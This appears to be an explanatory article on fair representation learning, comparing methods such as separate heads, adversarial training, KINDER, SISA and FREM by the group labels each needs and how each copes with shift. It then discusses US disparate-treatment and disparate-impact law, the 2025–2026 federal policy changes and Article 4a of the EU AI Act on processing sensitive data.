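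Less extreme changes can also widen the gap. In the three-cell example, suppose men at a new bank branch are distributed among the cells as before, but women are split 70%, 20% and 10%. The distance rises from 0.10 to 0.30, so a head that stayed within the 10-point certificate at the old branch could have a gap of 30 points at the new one.

Lechner and colleagues mention university and loan applicants, who differ from year to year and place to place. They also treat a change in the ratio between the groups as a problem, but their definition of the parity gap compares rates within each group, so a change in group sizes alone doesn't affect it.

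Changes in base rates do matter. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens when a condition becomes more or less common in a group but looks the same in people who have it. As in the tests of invariance within each label, equalized odds still holds after the change but demographic parity doesn't. If a head finds 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of other people, a rise in one group's base rate from 20% to 30% adds 8.5 points to that group's share of positive predictions. Apart from degenerate cases, no useful classifier can satisfy parity both before and after such a change. The proposed remedy is to estimate the new base rates from unlabelled data and adjust the classifier's thresholds, which makes the consumer responsible for fairness again.

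Equalized odds doesn't solve the problem of unknown tasks, because it depends on each task's labels. Lechner and colleagues prove that, even in a fixed population, no representation can both allow accurate predictions for two different tasks and guarantee equalized odds for every head on both, except in trivial cases such as equal base rates. For instance, if a representation can predict both illness and repayment, a lender can use the illness prediction to decide on loans. *Fair Representation* (2021), however, shows that a representation can exactly satisfy seven group fairness measures when they don't conflict with one another, and approximately satisfy them when they do.

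FARE and FRG don't contradict these impossibility results, because both use a sample from the population they certify for. When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian data from 2015 and tested it on data from 2016, its results got somewhat worse. FRG's guarantee still holds if the labels change, since demographic parity doesn't depend on them, but not if the distribution of people's features within each group changes. To certify a representation for a new population, the producer needs a new sample of people whose group membership is known.

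## Which group labels are needed, and may they be used?

Domain-independent and group-invariant training both need group labels during training. Group-invariant training doesn't need them at prediction time, and domain-independent training needs them then only if the model uses the known group's head.

| Method | Group labels needed in training | Needed at prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads, known group's head | Everyone's | The person's group |
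| Separate heads, summed scores | Everyone's | None |
| Adversarial training | Those of the people the adversary learns from | None |
| LEACE and KINDER | Those of the people used to find the directions to delete | None |
| Thresholds by estimated group | Those of the people used to train the estimator and set the thresholds | An estimate from the input |

Adversarial training is the more flexible of the two main methods. Alvi and colleagues' adversary could learn about one attribute from a separate dataset, whereas separate heads can learn only from images whose group is known. With any method, an engineer needs group labels to test whether the finished model is fair.

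### Several attributes at once

Three binary attributes make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 intersecting groups, so domain-independent training needs eight heads. Suppose half of 10,000 patients are women, 10% belong to an ethnic minority and 10% are over 75, and the three attributes are unrelated. The largest groups have 4,050 people each and the smallest have 50. If 6% of patients in each group have the disease, a head for one of the smallest groups is trained on only three patients with the disease. Adding the heads' scores gives that head as much weight as one trained on 4,050 people.

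The engineer can train one adversary to predict all eight groups, or a separate adversary for each attribute. Separate adversaries are simpler but can miss unfairness to people with a particular combination of attributes. Suppose a representation is a single bit, which is 1 for young women and older men and 0 for everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, the bit reveals neither sex nor age, so both adversaries do no better than chance. But a head that copies the bit gives a positive prediction to every young woman and to no older woman.

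Mogharabin and colleagues tested KINDER, which deletes directions that differ between groups, on combinations of attributes. The table compares it with the unmodified model and LEACE. Segmentation means outlining structures in an image, and the Dice score measures how well the outline overlaps the correct one. Higher values are better except in the last two rows, which report errors.

| Task and measure | Unmodified | LEACE | KINDER |
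|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Segmentation, worst racial group's Dice (%) | 77.4 | 80.3 | 80.4 |
| Segmentation, worst combination's Dice (%) | 67.5 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| CelebA faces, worst combination's accuracy (%) | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| Hospital records, worst combination's accuracy (%) | 65.8 | 58.3 | 68.7 |
| Hospital records, worst racial group's average error | 3.24 | 3.25 | 3.07 |
| Hospital records, worst combination's average error | 5.55 | 5.91 | 7.01 |

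KINDER usually helped the worst combination of attributes, but in the last task, predicting a number, it reduced the error for the worst racial group and raised it for the worst combination. This also happened with a second type of network. An engineer who checked only one attribute at a time would have missed the higher error for the combination.

Scores for small combinations are also unstable. KINDER's accuracy for the worst combination in hospital records was 68.7% here but 50% in the comparison with FR-Train described earlier. On eye-disease data, the unmodified model scored 0% for the worst combination and KINDER scored 41.5%. The 0% score probably means that very few patients were in that combination.

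The attributes to protect may also vary from place to place. One hospital may have to be fair by sex and another by race and age. With n possible attributes there are 2ⁿ subsets, and existing methods need a model for each. Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Domain Generalization with Heterogeneous Sensitive Attributes Across Domains*, proposed a single model, SISA, with two representations. One supports accurate prediction and is the same across domains, which here means settings such as patients' age bands or hair colours. The other is selectively invariant, meaning it is the same only across domains that protect the same attributes.

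SISA's second encoder receives a code listing the attributes to protect, and its output has one part for each attribute. During training, the model compares two versions of an image, each with its own code. For each attribute, the loss pulls the two versions' parts together if the codes match and pushes them at least a set distance apart if the codes differ. A further penalty reduces differences in the model's output between groups of people with the same label.

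Palakkadavath and colleagues compared SISA with separately trained models on CelebA, using four attributes. As the number of protected attributes rose, the separate models' AUC for predicting "attractive" fell from 86.4% to 81.5%, while SISA's fell from 85.1% to 84.6%. SISA took about 14.5 hours to train, while the separate models took almost 63 hours in total. With only two attributes, it is unclear whether SISA saves time, since it was faster on one chest X-ray task and slower on another. SISA still needs training labels for every attribute that someone might later want to protect.

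### Age and other continuous attributes

Separate heads require distinct groups, so an engineer using them for age has to divide people into bands. The choice of bands can hide unfairness. Suppose a population has equal numbers of people in their twenties, thirties, forties and fifties, and a model gives positive predictions to 10%, 50%, 50% and 10% of them, respectively. Splitting the population at 40 gives a rate of 30% on both sides, so the demographic parity gap is zero.

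Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, avoided bands by using generalised demographic parity:

GDP = E_S |E[Ŷ | S] − E[Ŷ]|

Here S is the attribute and Ŷ is the model's output. GDP is the average distance between the mean output at each age and the overall mean. In the example it is 20 percentage points.

To control GDP for many possible heads at once, they measure how much the representation depends on age:

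EIPM = E_S [max over v in V of |E[v(R) | S] − E[v(R)]|]

For each age, this finds the function v, from a chosen set V, whose average differs most between people of that age and everyone. That largest difference is an integral probability metric, a family that includes the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier. Any head in V has a GDP no larger than the EIPM.

The representation at one exact age is hard to estimate because a dataset may contain only one person of that age to the day. Kong and colleagues' method, FREM, therefore uses everyone else, weighted by closeness in age. With a Gaussian weight and a width of five years, someone five years older counts 61% as much as someone of the same age, and someone 15 years older counts about 1% as much. FREM adds the resulting estimate to the training loss. It doesn't need an adversary because it uses maximum mean discrepancy, which has an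 exact formula.

The tests of FREM used the Adult data, with age as the attribute, and crime rates in American communities, with the share of Black residents as the attribute. FREM balanced accuracy and GDP better than an adversary trained to predict the continuous attribute, and better than LAFTR and two other methods that split the attribute into two groups. On Adult, the two-group methods could not reduce GDP below a certain level. Adding more bands to one of them stopped helping at 10 bands on Adult and at 3 on the crime data.

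FREM handles only one continuous attribute, and its guarantee covers mainly smooth heads. HSIC and distance covariance also accept continuous attributes.

### Missing and wrong labels

Random labelling mistakes do the most damage to small groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and 10% of each group's labels are wrong. Then 180 people are labelled as minority members but only 90 of them are, so half of the examples used to train the minority's head come from the majority. The mistakes also make the model seem fairer than it is, because a true gap of 20 points between the groups would look like about 10. An adversary can still detect any difference between the true groups, but it gives the encoder a weaker signal.

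When group labels are missing, an engineer can estimate them. Estimated labels worked well for the CelebA thresholds in *OxonFair* but less well for FLAC on car photographs. Other methods, such as random image distortions, use no group labels in training.

There is little evidence on whether separate heads or adversaries better tolerate errors in group labels. Mogharabin and colleagues tested KINDER only on data with known group labels, and none of the direct comparisons between the two approaches varied the quality of the labels.

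### When does using the group count as disparate treatment?

Even an engineer who has the labels may not be allowed to use them. United States law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) summarises the distinction under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, by basing a decision explicitly on a protected characteristic or by deliberately using a stand-in for it. Disparate impact is an unjustified adverse effect of a practice that looks neutral.

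Title VI of the same act covers race, colour and national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include many hospitals and universities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) cites Supreme Court rulings that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. It also cites the 2023 ruling on university admissions, in which the court said that equal protection "cannot mean one thing when applied to one individual" and something else for a person of another colour. An explicit use of race is lawful only if it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

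Using the known group's head makes the decision depend explicitly on the group. In the blond-hair example, the women's head starts at −1.39 and the men's at −3.18. If a photograph adds 2 to either score, the model gives a 65% probability of blond hair if the person is recorded as a woman and 24% if recorded as a man. A rejected job applicant who could show the same dependence on group in a hiring model would have direct evidence of different treatment. Title VII also prohibits employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

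Adversarial training raises the issue less directly, because the engineer discards the adversary after training and the finished model applies one formula to everyone without receiving the group as an input. A model with separate heads and summed scores also applies one formula without receiving the group, but it still contains some parameters fitted only to men and others fitted only to women.

No court appears to have decided whether using group labels only in training can itself be disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues think such methods fit well with *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In that 2009 case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because of the candidates' race, but accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all races when designing a test.

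### Can hidden differences in treatment be worse?

Lipton and colleagues nevertheless argue against relying on disparate learning processes, their term for methods that use the protected attribute in training but produce a model that doesn't take it as input. Adversarial training and separate heads with summed scores are both examples.

Their first argument is that a model may not need the group label as an input. If the other features x determine the group exactly, so that z = g(x), then any rule f(x, z) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without formally using the label. Lipton and colleagues see no reason why the new rule should be less legally suspect. The networks that Lohaus and colleagues trained with a fairness penalty came close to this solution. An adversary that receives the representation discourages it, but one that receives only the output does not.

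Their second argument concerns features that only partly reveal the group. They invented data on 2,000 job applicants, in which past employers had hired on experience alone and women had less experience on average. A group-blind method brought the hiring rates for men and women close together by giving credit for long hair, which was more common among women. It rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary model would have hired, and hired some long-haired men instead. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a similar problem in university admissions, where such a method can favour applicants in human-computer interaction over those in machine learning because more women have historically chosen the former.

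They also prove that a separate threshold for each group is at least as accurate as any group-blind rule that accepts the same share of men and the same share of women. The thresholds select the people in each group who are most likely to succeed, as in Xian and colleagues' calculation. An engineer can also set the thresholds so that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a positive decision.

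The proof shows what openly treating groups differently could achieve, not that the law permits it. It assumes that the engineer knows each person's true probability of success, and it compares rules by accuracy and rates of positive decisions. It leaves out some reasons for preferring a group-blind model, such as a rejected applicant's objection to being judged by a different standard.

### Federal policy since April 2025

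On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to review pending cases that depend on it.

The U.S. Department of Justice then removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, effective December 10, 2025. It argued that this liability pushes institutions to change outcomes by treating racial groups differently. Other agencies followed in 2026:

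- The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued a similar rule in June.
- ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported the same change for schools in July.
- The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- The health department also issued a final rule, which matters for medical models and is the subject of KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

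The changes are not complete. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed or narrowed three protections. Two organisations sued over that change on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

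Workers can still sue employers over disparate impact, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces this liability to a 1971 Supreme Court decision and notes that Congress added it to Title VII in 1991. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs can't enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, so enforcement depended on the agencies that are now abandoning them.

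These changes reduce the federal pressure to close gaps between groups, but they don't make it safer to use group membership in a decision. The Justice Department's argument might be used against adversarial training, since an engineer who trains a model to equalise outcomes between races is considering race on purpose. The department's own guidance is not entirely consistent. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out that in July 2025 the Attorney General had advised recipients of federal money to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, which requires group labels.

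### The European Union's rule on sensitive data

European Union law allows organisations to process "special categories" of personal data to detect and correct bias. These include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The permission is in Article 4a of the AI Act, which replaced the earlier Article 10(5) and was added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. Sex and age are not special categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

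The processing must be "strictly necessary", and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
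- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The new rule also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. It doesn't require these additional organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

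The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". The Council and Parliament raised the standard, as the EU's data protection authorities had recommended, according to the National Law Review. The campaign group EDRi still argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

Developers can use Article 4a to obtain group labels for either adversarial training or separate heads, if they meet its conditions. They may find it hard to show strict necessity if a method without group labels works about as well, as random image distortions did in Tan and colleagues' benchmark. The deletion rule also makes later checks harder, because certifying a representation for a new population requires a new sample with group labels.

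Using the known group's head is harder to reconcile with Article 4a when the group is a special category, such as ethnicity. The model would need each new person's ethnicity for as long as it was in use, but under the article the organisation is supposed to delete such data after correcting the bias. Summing the heads' scores avoids this problem. No court appears to have ruled on how Article 4a applies to either method.

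A decision can still be discriminatory even if the decision-maker had permission to process the data. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics. An insurer that used a different pricing head for each sex would face the same objection, even if this made its predictions more accurate.
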